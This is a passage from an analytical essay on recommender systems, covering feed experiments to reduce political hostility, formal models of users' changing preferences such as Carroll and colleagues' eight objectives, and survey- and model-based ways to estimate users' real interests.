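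Milli and colleagues explored a gentler variant of their feed, which ranked posts by users' stated preferences and used hostility towards the other side only to break ties, favouring the less hostile posts. This greatly reduced hostile posts without showing people more from their own side. The tie-break affects the ranking a lot because many posts tie on a three-point scale. They did not test whether using such a feed would change how people feel about their opponents.

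### Bridging

A platform can promote posts that people on both sides value instead of removing bad ones. *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (2024) describes a bridging recommender as one that emphasises content endorsed by people whose views have differed in the past. Suppose 95% of Tom's side and 15% of the other side like an angry post about immigration, while 50% of each side like a more careful one. If the sides are equal in size, the angry post wins on average approval, by 55% to 50%. A simple bridging rule could score each post by its approval on the side that likes it less, and the careful post would then win by 50% to 15%.

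The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the most thorough test of such ideas so far. The organisers invited researchers to propose new ranking algorithms, and a panel of experts judged the entries. Three came from the competition and the organisers added two of their own:

- One moved up "bridging" posts and comments, which a classifier identified by qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
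- Another did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
- A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Democrats and average Republicans would find valuable.
- The last added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political leanings, matched to the user's interests.

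A browser extension applied these algorithms to Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. The study included 9,386 people and ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through a presidential election. Each person received one of the five algorithms or the platforms' normal ranking.

Across the five algorithms, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by an average of about 1.5 degrees, because they felt both warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's average growth in the United States of about 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction equals around two and a half years of growth. The effect would feel smaller than that comparison suggests. If Tom responded like the average participant, his gap would fall from 65 degrees to 63.5.

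On the full index, which also included people's comfort with friends from each party, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Two of the five algorithms had a statistically significant effect individually, the one that also demoted toxic posts (0.042) and the one that added news (0.044). The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so one significant result could easily be due to chance. Chance is less likely here because all five algorithms moved dislike in the same direction and the change was close in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

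People reported slightly worse experiences with the calmer feeds, mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. The two algorithms that added these also introduced content from accounts people had not chosen to follow. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32, so X could apparently have made its feed slightly less polarising while increasing the time people spent there.

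The study found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained more news. Trust in other people did rise, by 1.7 points out of 100.

The effect might be larger if a platform adopted one of these algorithms for everyone. The extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and it could not change what other people posted. Politicians and popular accounts might plausibly write differently if contempt no longer brought them an audience, but a browser extension can't test that.

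### Less contempt or less conflict?

Stray and colleagues want feeds to turn destructive conflict into constructive conflict, a goal they take from conflict resolution. They regard disagreement as a normal part of democracy and do not want feeds to make people agree. Tom might want less immigration and his neighbour more. A feed that met this goal could leave both opinions unchanged, as long as the two were still willing to argue about it and to accept losing a vote. A platform could therefore pursue the goal without deciding who is right about immigration.

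The case for reranking everyone's feed to reduce contempt is weaker if contempt mostly makes politics unpleasant and does little other harm. Stray and colleagues cite research linking contempt to intolerance, distrust and weaker support for democratic norms, but they acknowledge that other scholars find little evidence that it leads people to support undemocratic behaviour or violence. Their own results give those scholars some support, since people came to dislike their opponents less without becoming measurably less supportive of partisan violence.

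Another objection is that calming people can favour the status quo. People who benefit from present arrangements can usually discuss them politely, while those who are harmed may need anger to get attention. The algorithm that demoted toxic posts also penalised moral outrage, so it could rank a thoughtful post about community policing above a furious one about a death in police custody. Bridging has a similar bias, because a demand that one side overwhelmingly rejects will score badly even if it is just. Many reforms that both sides now accept began as such demands.

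Leaving a feed ranked by engagement can also help one side, since X's algorithm was already favouring conservative posts in 2023. But the objection is a good reason not to treat all anger as destructive. The rule used by Piccardi and colleagues is safer in this respect, because a post had to show at least four of the eight features to be moved. An angry demand for change that did not attack democracy or write off the other side would probably have stayed where it was.

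A platform could check for the problem by measuring whose posts lose reach when it penalises outrage, and whether users become less likely to protest or campaign. The surveys in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge covered trust, empathy, knowledge and support for violence, but not ordinary political activity.

### Treating everyone or singling people out

Most of these experiments applied one rule to everyone in the treatment group. Other methods target individuals, such as the Redirect Method, which Google's Jigsaw unit developed with outside partners. When someone's searches suggest an interest in an extremist group such as Islamic State, it shows them adverts that lead to videos undermining the group's message. The pilot counted clicks and minutes watched, so we know what people saw but not whether they changed their minds.

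*Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024) goes further and proposes a recommender that would adjust each user's feed to reduce polarisation, using clicks as its only information about them. It would face the problem described above, that a click on a hostile video may mean agreement, curiosity or disgust. Sparr trained simulated recommenders both to depolarise users and to polarise them, so a company could presumably build such a system for one purpose and use it for the other.

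| Intervention | Who receives it | What the system needs to know about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Everyone | Nothing beyond the accounts they follow |
| Fewer like-minded sources | Everyone | Whether they lean left or right |
| Fewer hostile partisan posts | Everyone | Nothing, because it classifies posts |
| Bridging | Everyone | Nothing about the individual |
| Added news | Everyone | Topics that interest them |
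| A month of opposing messages | Paid volunteers | Their party, which they stated |
| Redirect Method | People who make certain searches | Whether a search suggests extremist sympathies |
| Individual steering (proposed) | Each user differently | Their opinions, inferred from clicks |

None of the feed experiments selected people because they seemed increasingly polarised, so they can't show whether treating only users like Tom would work better. The limited evidence gives little reason to think it would. Neither Nyhan and colleagues nor Piccardi and colleagues found that their treatments affected some kinds of user significantly more than others, although an unusually susceptible group could have been too small to detect.

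A rule that demotes hostile posts for everyone would affect Tom without the platform having to label him. It would also affect people who watch the same videos for good reasons, but they would only see some posts ranked lower, and the platform would record nobody as a potential extremist. To single Tom out, the platform would have to judge correctly what his viewing means, and its logs are not good enough for that.

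## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

Even a platform that understood Tom's viewing perfectly would have to decide which of his preferences to serve. In January he would have hated the videos he welcomes in June, and the feed may have helped to change him. Nadia's preferences change within a night. At 11 p.m. she wants to be asleep by midnight, at 1 a.m. she wants the next video, and at breakfast she wishes she had stopped. A system designed to do what is best by the user's own standards has to choose among these preferences, and its recommendations affect which of them the user will hold later.

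### Rewards that change

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues put this problem in mathematical form. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov decision process. This is a model with a set of situations *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T* that gives the probability of each next situation, and one fixed reward function *R* that scores every step. They replace it with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

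⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*<sub>θ</sub>⟩

Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person could be in. A cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>. The transition function now gives the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state together, so an action can change the person as well as the world.

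Any of the reward functions can score any step, even one when the person was in a different state. For example, Tom can have a view in January about what the app should show him in June, or in June about what it should have shown him in January.

The designer has to decide which changes count as a new θ. Carroll and colleagues think it would be odd to say that someone's preferences have changed just because they no longer want breakfast after eating it. Nadia's case is harder, because her deeper values may be the same at 1 a.m. as at 11 p.m., but she would score the next video very differently.

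A decision process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In symbols, no policy π maximises the expected total of *R*<sub>θ</sub> for all θ in Θ. If such a policy exists, it is the natural one to choose. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which of the person's possible reward functions should count.

### Bob and Diana

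Carroll and colleagues illustrate normative ambiguity with the example of a man called Bob. At each step, a system either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In each state, he scores the two actions as follows.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
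| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

No policy is best for both versions of Bob. Natural Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while influenced Bob always wants to see them, even if he stopped believing.

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning usually score each step by the user's reaction at the time. Under this scoring, the first push scores −100, because natural Bob dislikes it, and each later push scores 100, because influenced Bob likes it. Over *H* steps, pushing every time totals −100 + 100(*H* − 1), while doing nothing totals 10*H*. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 against 0), but pushing scores higher over three (100 against 30), and the gap grows with each further step. With any horizon longer than two steps, the system therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one.

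Carroll and colleagues argue that this rule can't be defended by correcting the scores. A defender might say that natural Bob should score the first push at −10,000 if he truly dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores to compensate, natural Bob could respond, and the adjustments would never end.

They then tell a different story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and doomscrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to work out, which energises her. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Energised Diana scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and will resent it.

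The same system would override tired Diana just as it overrode natural Bob, but in her case many people would say it was helping. Nadia's recovery could follow the same pattern. She might hate the first prompt to put her phone down, then sleep better and want a prompt every night.

A rule based only on the numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike. It must either make Bob a conspiracy theorist and get Diana to be more active, or do neither. One could object that the model omits whatever makes the cases different, such as whether the system misled the person. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller model might separate them, but doubt that designers could capture everything relevant. The objection still matters for a platform, because it suggests that the platform would need some record of how users came to want things, as well as what they want.

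### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each giving a different answer to which of a person's changing preferences should count. They test these objectives on several examples, including one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Left alone, he does not pursue it. An AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but he would then hate living as one.

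In the table, *R*(*t*; θ) is the score the person would give step *t* if they were in state θ, θ<sub>t</sub> is their actual state at that step, and *E* is the expected value. The sums run over all *H* steps. Bob starts in his natural state, and *H* is greater than two.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | *E*[Σ *R*(*t*; θ<sub>t</sub>)] | Push | Leave alone |
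| Myopic | *E*[*R*(*t*; θ<sub>t</sub>)], for the next step only | Leave alone | Push |
| Final | *E*[Σ *R*(*t*; θ<sub>H</sub>)] | Push | Push until the last step |
| Initial | *E*[Σ *R*(*t*; θ<sub>0</sub>)] | Leave alone | Push |
| Privileged | *E*[Σ *R*(*t*; θ\*)], where the designer picks θ\* | Depends on θ\* | Depends on θ\* |
| Natural shifts | *E*[Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> *P*<sub>inaction</sub>(θ<sub>t</sub> = θ) *R*(*t*; θ)] | Leave alone | Push |
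| Constrained real-time | *E*[Σ *R*(*t*; θ<sub>t</sub>)], among policies that leave θ on its inaction course | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| ParetoUD | Nothing; it looks for an efficient policy that every θ finds at least as good as inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Diana's column would be the same as Bob's, with "nudge" in place of "push".

### Scoring each moment by the person living it

The real-time objective is appealing because the person who experiences a moment seems the best judge of it, but it rewards a system for giving people preferences that are easier to satisfy. It would keep showing Nadia videos at 1 a.m. because she wants them then. It would show Tom hostile videos, and it would make him more hostile if that led him to enjoy his feed more.

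Adding up the scores of a person's different selves can even favour a change that every version of the person opposes. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the changed self scores them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction by 5 points. Over three steps, inaction earns 15. Influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the changed self scores both options higher. A feed might similarly raise its total by making Tom more excitable, even if neither the calm Tom nor the excitable one wanted that. The total is meaningful only if a point from one self is worth the same as a point from another, and economists and philosophers dispute whether it is.

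The myopic objective also uses the person's current reaction but counts only the next step, so the system gains nothing by changing anyone's later preferences. This protects natural Bob but not Derek, whose ambitious self welcomes the first push. The system would still show Tom each hostile video he was likely to enjoy, and Nadia each gripping one.

The simulated news site described earlier showed that a system designed to be myopic may not stay so. Carroll and colleagues use YouTube to illustrate another way this can happen. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on the length of the whole session. Such a system optimises only its next choice, but its prediction depends on what it will recommend later. If the company repeatedly deploys the system, collects data and retrains the predictor, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the policy a long-horizon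 learner would have found. Real feeds change too often for the argument to apply exactly.

### Trusting one version of the person

The final objective judges everything that happened by the preferences the person has at the end. People often judge better in hindsight, and Nadia's view at breakfast is a good guide to whether she should have stopped at midnight. But the system can influence those final preferences. In Bob's case, a single step is enough. If the system pushes him, the influenced Bob scores the push at 100, whereas if it does nothing, the natural Bob scores that at only 10. In Derek's stranger case, the best policy under this objective keeps him writing poetry, which he hates, until the last step, then stops so that the ambitious Derek returns and approves of it all.

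If Tom's later judgement decided the matter, a system could make him hostile to any degree as long as he was grateful afterwards, and he already says he is. The same standard would protect Nadia only if it used her judgement the next morning. If it used her judgement a year later, the system could meet it equally well by helping her to stop or by wearing down her wish to stop.

The initial objective avoids this by scoring everything by the preferences the person had at the start. It would let Nadia stop at the time she had chosen at 11 p.m., and it would keep hostile videos away from Tom if it had learned his preferences in January. It seems to give the system no incentive to change anyone's preferences, since new ones cannot improve the score.

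However, it can lock a person in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system. The system would then always use influenced Bob's scores, and would push him at every step. If Bob returned to his natural state and asked it to stop, it would ignore him and push him back. Regular retraining might not help, because a Bob who is still a conspiracy theorist would ask for more of the same. Tom's outcome would also depend on when the system learned his preferences. If it learned them in June, it would protect his hostility against any later change of heart, including one he reached by talking to his neighbour.

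A separate problem is that serving someone's original preferences can change those preferences and leave the person miserable. In the poet example, Ambitious Derek wants to be a poet, so the system makes him one, but being a poet turns him into someone who hates it. He then scores his life at −10 at every step, yet the system carries on because his original self would have approved.

Under the privileged objective, the designer picks one cognitive state, θ\*, and judges outcomes by the person's preferences in that state, whether or not the person is in it. The obvious choice for Nadia is the reflective self that wants ten videos and a night's sleep, but there is no obvious choice for Tom. Carroll and colleagues mention the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to use what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can put Tom in that state and ask him, so the platform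 would have to estimate what a better-informed Tom would think about immigration, and the estimate might depend heavily on the views of whoever made it. Even a well-chosen θ\* can lead to Derek's problem, since satisfying the privileged self may turn the person into somebody else.

### Following the course of a life without the system

Natural shifts is meant to avoid lock-in without relying on preferences that the system has produced. Like part of the penalty for induced preference shifts described earlier, it scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then under the inaction baseline. The system could serve an interest in politics that Tom would have developed anyway, but not a hostility it had created. Nadia would still want to sleep at midnight if no feed had been holding her attention, so the system would let her sleep.

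The weakness is that a life without the system may not go well either. If Tom's friends would have made him just as hostile, this objective would supply the hostile videos. *Constructive Alignment* similarly argues that comparison with no intervention helps limit manipulation, but that when someone's preferences are already developing harmfully, as in addiction, intervention may be needed to protect their agency. Natural shifts also still allows the system to influence people. Derek would go on wanting to be a poet if left alone, so the system would push him.

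The constrained real-time objective closes that gap by allowing only policies under which the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. Among those policies, it ranks highest the one the person enjoys most at the time. It would forbid making Tom hostile or making 1 a.m. Nadia want another video, but it would also forbid welcome changes, such as a feed that calmed Tom down. Almost anything a person watches may change them a little, so a strict version might forbid nearly every feed. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues tried, doing nothing was the only policy the objective allowed.

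### Requiring every self to agree

Their own proposal is ParetoUD, short for "Pareto-unambiguous desirability". A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

*EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(inaction) for every θ in Θ,

where *EU*<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total reward as scored by the person in state θ. From the policies that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. The test never adds one self's points to another's, so it does not matter whether they use the same scale.

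ParetoUD allows some influence. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but all of Taylor's selves agree that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore persuade Taylor to take up either career, although the test gives no reason to pick one over the other.

When a person's possible selves disagree, the test usually permits no intervention. Each push changes the score from 10 to −100 by natural Bob's standards, a loss of 110, and from −100 to 100 by influenced Bob's, a gain of 200. Natural Bob's loss rules out even one push, however large the gain. For the same reason, Diana's trainer can't nudge her. Every self that some policy could produce also has a veto, so a Tom who would exist only after a year of propaganda could block an improvement that all the other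 Toms wanted. *Constructive Alignment* objects that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations.

A recommender also has no obvious way to do nothing, because it has to put something at the top of the feed. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. What counts as inaction determines which of a person's selves can veto a change. If it means keeping the present engagement ranking, 1 a.m. Nadia can block any change that would help her stop, but if it means having no app, 11 p.m. Nadia can block the engagement ranking. Under ParetoUD, a platform might at least be able to correct a wrong polling date for Tom, since his January and June selves would both want that, but it could neither promote nor demote hostile videos that they disagree about.

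The choice among the eight objectives matters less for Nadia than for Tom. Over one night, Nadia's preferences at 11 p.m., at breakfast and on reflection all favour stopping, so the initial, final and privileged objectives agree. The objectives that favour carrying on are mainly those that use her preferences at 1 a.m. For Tom, the initial and final objectives favour opposite recommendations. A platform could therefore help Nadia stop without a complete theory of which preferences count, as long as it judged one night at a time, but any ranking of Tom's political videos would favour his preferences at one time over his preferences at another.

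### What philosophers say about changing selves

Philosophers have studied the same problem in the choices people make for themselves. Parfit (1973) argued that a later self may be only weakly connected to an earlier one, and is then less bound by the earlier self's promises. On this view, Nadia's plan at 11 p.m. has a strong claim on her two hours later, because she has hardly changed. Tom's views at 20 would have a weaker claim on him at 60. The six months since January are closer to Nadia's two hours, so Tom's January views should probably still carry some weight. But we cannot tell from the degree of connection what weakened it, and a feed should not gain authority by changing Tom thoroughly.

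Carroll and colleagues compare their initial objective to Parfit's "present-aim theory", which holds that a person should act on present aims without giving special weight to future ones. Parfit also discussed a rival view, the self-interest theory, under which people should do what will be best for them in the long run. This is harder to turn into a formula because it doesn't specify who judges what is best. In his later work, Parfit doubted that anyone can judge a whole life from outside time, since every judgment is made at some moment.

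In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes that a person whose current and possible future values conflict should choose as "an aggregate of different selves", using a weighted average of every self's utilities. He came to the problem while deciding whether to adopt a child, when his values at the time conflicted with those he might have as a parent. He rejects the ideas that a person's utilities never really change, that a higher-order utility function can rank the others, and that each person has one true utility function, which resembles the privileged objective.

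The answer then depends on the weights. Suppose natural Bob has a weight of *w* and influenced Bob has 1 − *w*. Natural Bob loses 110 from a push and influenced Bob gains 200, so the push raises the weighted total if 200(1 − *w*) > 110*w*, or *w* < 0.645. Equal weights would favour making Bob a conspiracy theorist, and natural Bob would need about 65% of the weight to prevent it. If each self's weight depended on how long it lasted, a system could increase influenced Bob's share simply by creating him and keeping him that way. Avoiding this would require weights that reflect how each self came about.

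Carroll and colleagues see Pettigrew's theory as a significant step forward but raise other difficulties. Someone who reassesses the weights at every decision may make inconsistent plans. And Bob's present utilities may already include how much he cares about the happiness of the conspiracy theorist he could become, in which case giving that future self a separate weight would count the concern twice.

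According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher L. A. Paul holds that a person has no rational basis for a decision that will change who they are, and she did not find Pettigrew's solution convincing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies her work to AI assistants and notes that these assistants mostly have no access to such transformative experiences.

A platform might still predict better than Tom how he will feel in six months, because it has data on many similar users who went through the change. Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to use data on many people to learn which selves are possible and how people change from one to another. Their method assumes that people in the same cognitive state have the same preferences and change in the same ways. But even if the platform could predict perfectly that Tom will be glad of his new views, it would still have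 to decide whether his gladness should count.

The comparison with adopting a child is also limited, because Pettigrew knew he faced a choice and could take a long time over it. Tom only chose one video after another, and may never have considered whether to become a person who despises his opponents.

### Attempts since 2025

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* uses Pettigrew's idea to criticise systems that learn only from the past, because they give all the weight to past selves and none to future ones. In the paper's simulations, anchoring a system more strongly to historical preferences consistently left the population worse off, and updating the system's model of users quickly could offset some of the harm. Quick updating helps when people change for their own reasons. When the system itself causes the change, however, quick updating brings back the main problem with the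 real-time objective, because the system soon starts trying to satisfy preferences it has produced.

*Constructive Alignment* instead sets limits on how a system may pursue a user's well-being. Besides capping how far and how fast preferences may shift, it asks that a system:

- keep conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values below a set level;
- follow a course that the person would still endorse at the end;
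- not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind the person's preferences;
- keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

The limit on conflict fits Nadia's case, because what she wants at 1 a.m. works against her goals, and the limit on factual errors fits Tom's. The paper doesn't extend that second limit to moral disagreement, so a platform could stop showing Tom invented crime figures without taking a position on how much immigration there should be.

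Endorsement at the end has the same weakness as the final objective, since the system may have shaped the person who gives it. The other limits offer some protection, because they stop the system from gaining Tom's approval by misleading him or greatly changing his preferences. How much they protect him depends on numbers the paper leaves open, including how much conflict or change to tolerate. The paper presents its five limits as one possible set, based on value judgments that designers should state openly.

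Tests of AI assistants often assume an answer to which preferences should count, without discussing it. *HorizonBench* (2026) generates months of conversation with simulated users whose preferences change after life events. It uses their earlier preferences as tempting wrong answers, so an assistant does well by following the latest ones. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which is based on real engagement histories, treats an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated pattern as a possible change in what the user wants. By that standard, a single early night would be noise, and Nadia's months of scrolling past 1 a.m. would look like her real preference. But compulsive use is also a stable pattern, so repetition alone can't distinguish it from a real preference.

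*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should take account of some changes in people's moral judgments and ignore others, and that telling them apart requires understanding what caused them. A change that came from careful thought should count for more than one that came from inattention. *HorizonBench* already records the life event behind each simulated change in preference. A future version could include changes caused by the assistant and test whether the assistant treats them differently from changes that follow a new job or the birth of a child.

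## Building a corrected utility function for a user

Suppose a platform gives Nadia's wish to be asleep by midnight more weight than her wish for the next video. It still needs a score for every video it could show her, and she will never rate more than a few of them. A corrected utility function would supply those scores, leaving out whatever the designer judges to be mistaken or compulsive in her behaviour. Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate one, and each depends on an assumption that viewing data alone can't confirm.

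### When longer sessions are worth less

In the potato-chip model, more gripping videos lengthen Nadia's sessions and make her nights worse. But sessions also lengthen when the videos get better, so a platform can't use session length as the score. As before, *p* is the share of videos that grip her. Let *q* be the chance, after each video, that her reflective self still wants another, *v* the value of each video she wants, and *W* the value of the sleep it displaces. Kleinberg and colleagues show that on average:

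videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each equation, the first term covers the videos she wanted and the second covers those she watched after she would have liked to stop. The table keeps *v* at 3 and *W* at 1, as in the earlier example, and compares two ways of lengthening her sessions.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Videos per night | Value to Nadia |
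|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present feed | 90% | 50% | 11 | 19 |
| More interesting videos | 95% | 50% | 21 | 39 |
| More gripping videos | 90% | 91.7% | 21 | 9 |

Both changes raise Nadia's viewing to 21 videos a night, but one doubles the value of her night and the other halves it. If the platform only makes its videos more gripping, engagement peaks at the point where the value to the user reaches zero, which for Nadia is 30 videos a night.

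Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could tell the two cases apart by surveying people after sessions of different lengths. In the model, with *p* at 95%, a night of 20 videos is worth about 6 to Nadia, a night of 40 about 1 and a night of 60 about −10. Satisfaction that rises with session length and then falls would suggest that the videos are valuable but hard to stop watching. The platform could also insert a break and see who leaves, since people who want more will probably carry on. But it should not simply minimise regret, because people who never open the app have no sessions to regret.

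These tests can estimate how often the impulsive self is in control, but the priority of the reflective self remains an assumption.

### Temptation and the alternatives

Knowing what each video is worth would not be enough either, because people may not choose the best one. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) describe how one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first Netflix DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight.

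In their model, every option has an enrichment, which is how much it offers of what the user genuinely wants, and a temptation, which is its immediate appeal. People choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two. The table uses invented figures for Nadia, whose choices put a weight of 0.4 on enrichment and 0.6 on temptation.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
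| Guitar lesson | 5 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Concert clip | 3 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Rival app | −2 | 8 | 4.0 |
| Sleep | 6 | 2 | 3.6 |

If Nadia would otherwise open the rival app, recommending the guitar lesson loses her to that app, so the platform should offer the concert clip. If she would otherwise sleep, the clip keeps her awake, so the platform should offer the lesson or nothing. Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to pick, at each step, the item that gives the most enrichment on average, given the user's likely alternatives. In simulations and on a public set of film ratings, their method did better than systems that don't account for temptation. They think it suits YouTube or Netflix better than a feed where people see posts as soon as they appear.

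A platform can't observe enrichment or temptation directly. Anwar and colleagues estimate them by assuming that ratings depend more on enrichment than choices do, because people usually think more when they rate something. If Nadia watches quarrels to the end and then gives them one star, that suggests she watched out of temptation. Tom watches hostile videos and rates them highly, so a platform using this method would conclude that they enrich him. The platform would also have to guess whether Nadia would otherwise be sleeping or using another app on a given night.

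### Learning from whether people come back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose judging a session by its effect on later visits. In their model, each session temporarily raises the rate at which a person opens the app again. Impulsive appeal has an effect that fades quickly, while real value has one that lasts. The extra rate at time *t* after a session is:

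α₁β₁e<sup>−β₁*t*</sup> + α₂β₂e<sup>−β₂*t*</sup>

Here α₁ measures the session's impulsive appeal and α₂ its value to the user, while β₁ and β₂ set how fast each effect fades. Agarwal and colleagues mostly use 4 for β₁ and 1 for β₂. Suppose time is measured in days, a session of quarrels has an α₁ of 0.4 and an α₂ of 0.1, and a session of guitar lessons has those values swapped. Immediately afterwards, the quarrels raise Nadia's rate of return by 1.7 visits a day and the lessons by 0.8. A day later, the quarrels add only about 0.07 and the lessons about 0.15.

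Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the effects of impulse and value if the two fade at different speeds and if what the feed shows does not depend on when the person visited before. Real recommenders break the second condition because they update the feed after each visit. In simulations, the method found the items with the highest possible value, while ranking by engagement achieved only about half that value even when impulse and value conflicted slightly. But one of the tests used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many, so a platform would have to pool data from similar people.

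The method fails when impulsive appeal lasts as long as value does. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction, in which people may return whatever their experience was like. They expect return visits to be, on average, a better guide than engagement, which may be right. But Nadia has come back almost every night for months, so the method would probably treat the videos that keep her awake as good for her.

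### Asking people instead

Surveys and feedback buttons measure value more directly, but few people use them. In 2021 Milli, Belli and Hardt proposed getting more from this feedback by choosing an "anchor", a behaviour whose meaning the designer is willing to assume. Their anchor was Twitter's button for seeing a type of post less often, and they assumed that a post had no value to someone who pressed it. The system could then learn how strongly likes, replies and other common behaviours indicate value. The assumption is reasonable for clickbait, but less so if Tom presses the button because an accurate report embarrasses his side.

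In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues collected what platforms had learned about such "non-engagement signals". According to the Digital Wellness Lab, their paper came out of a workshop that Pinterest organised with experts from seven platforms. The signals include surveys about individual posts and evidence that many different kinds of people engage with a post. Pinterest also uses independent assessments of quality, but according to MediaPost's *Pinterest Shares Ranking Secrets As It Shifts Signals*, the company warns that relying too heavily on these signals can make the service worse for users.

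Facebook now uses survey answers to rank its short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" A small model learns to predict the answers from the main system's predictions, so it can score videos that nobody has been asked about. Facebook then ranks a video modestly higher if the predicted interest is strong and lower if it is weak.

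The survey showed that only 48.3% of the videos the company's old rules identified as true interests really were, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. People apparently got videos that suited them better. But Nadia could truthfully answer at 1 a.m. that a quarrel matched her interests, and Tom could say the same of a hostile video, so this correction might barely change either feed.

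The wording of a survey question matters a great deal. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared three questions on a large social media platform in 18 countries: whether a video matched the person's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Without survey answers, a model predicted with 78% accuracy whether someone would come back the next day. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while adding the answer about whether the video was worth their time made no difference.

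Bakhshi and colleagues therefore changed the ranking to use predicted answers to the question about returning. The system raises a video's score when the predicted chance of a positive answer is at least 76% and lowers it when the chance is below 38%. In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, while "not interested" responses fell by 2.6% and reports of bad content by 1.4%. The change seems to have reduced the number of unwanted videos people were shown.

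However, testing whether a survey question predicts return visits judges its usefulness to the business. Of the three questions, the one about time well spent is closest to a question about utility, and it did not predict return visits. Nadia might say that she is very likely to come back for more quarrels and that they are a waste of her time. Her feed would then depend on which question the company chose.

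### Ranking by stated values

Language models let a system ask a user about their general values and apply the answers to posts they have never seen. The value-weighting system mentioned earlier, from *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, uses 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each value. The user's weights for the values range from −1 to 1, and a post's total is the weighted sum of its scores.

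The model's scores were slightly closer to the average human rating than an individual person's were. In the first experiment, people looked at two versions of their own X feed and tried to pick the one ranked by a value they held. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They always recognised feeds ranked by concern for nature, but did no better than chance when the value was avoiding upset to others. Feeds that combined several values were harder to recognise.

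Such a system could show Nadia fewer quarrels, though it wouldn't determine when the feed should stop. Its effect on Tom depends on the values he chooses. Suppose he gives "societal security" a weight of 1 and "tolerance" 0.5. An angry post about immigration scores 6 for security and 0 for tolerance, so its weighted total is 6. A careful post scores 3 and 4, which gives it a total of 5, so the angry post ranks first. The classifier gives a post 0 for tolerance whether the post ignores tolerance or attacks it, so the angry post isn't penalised for being intolerant.

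Other systems accept a wider range of instructions. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes one that reranks feeds by any of 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. *AgentRecommender* (2026) works without the platform's cooperation. It uses language-model agents to search the platform's recommendations for items that meet the user's stated requirements. In tests with films, music and shopping, it produced suitable recommendations when the platforms' own systems did not. All these systems make it easier to act on what users say they want, but they do not establish whether users have described it well.

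### Modelling mistakes

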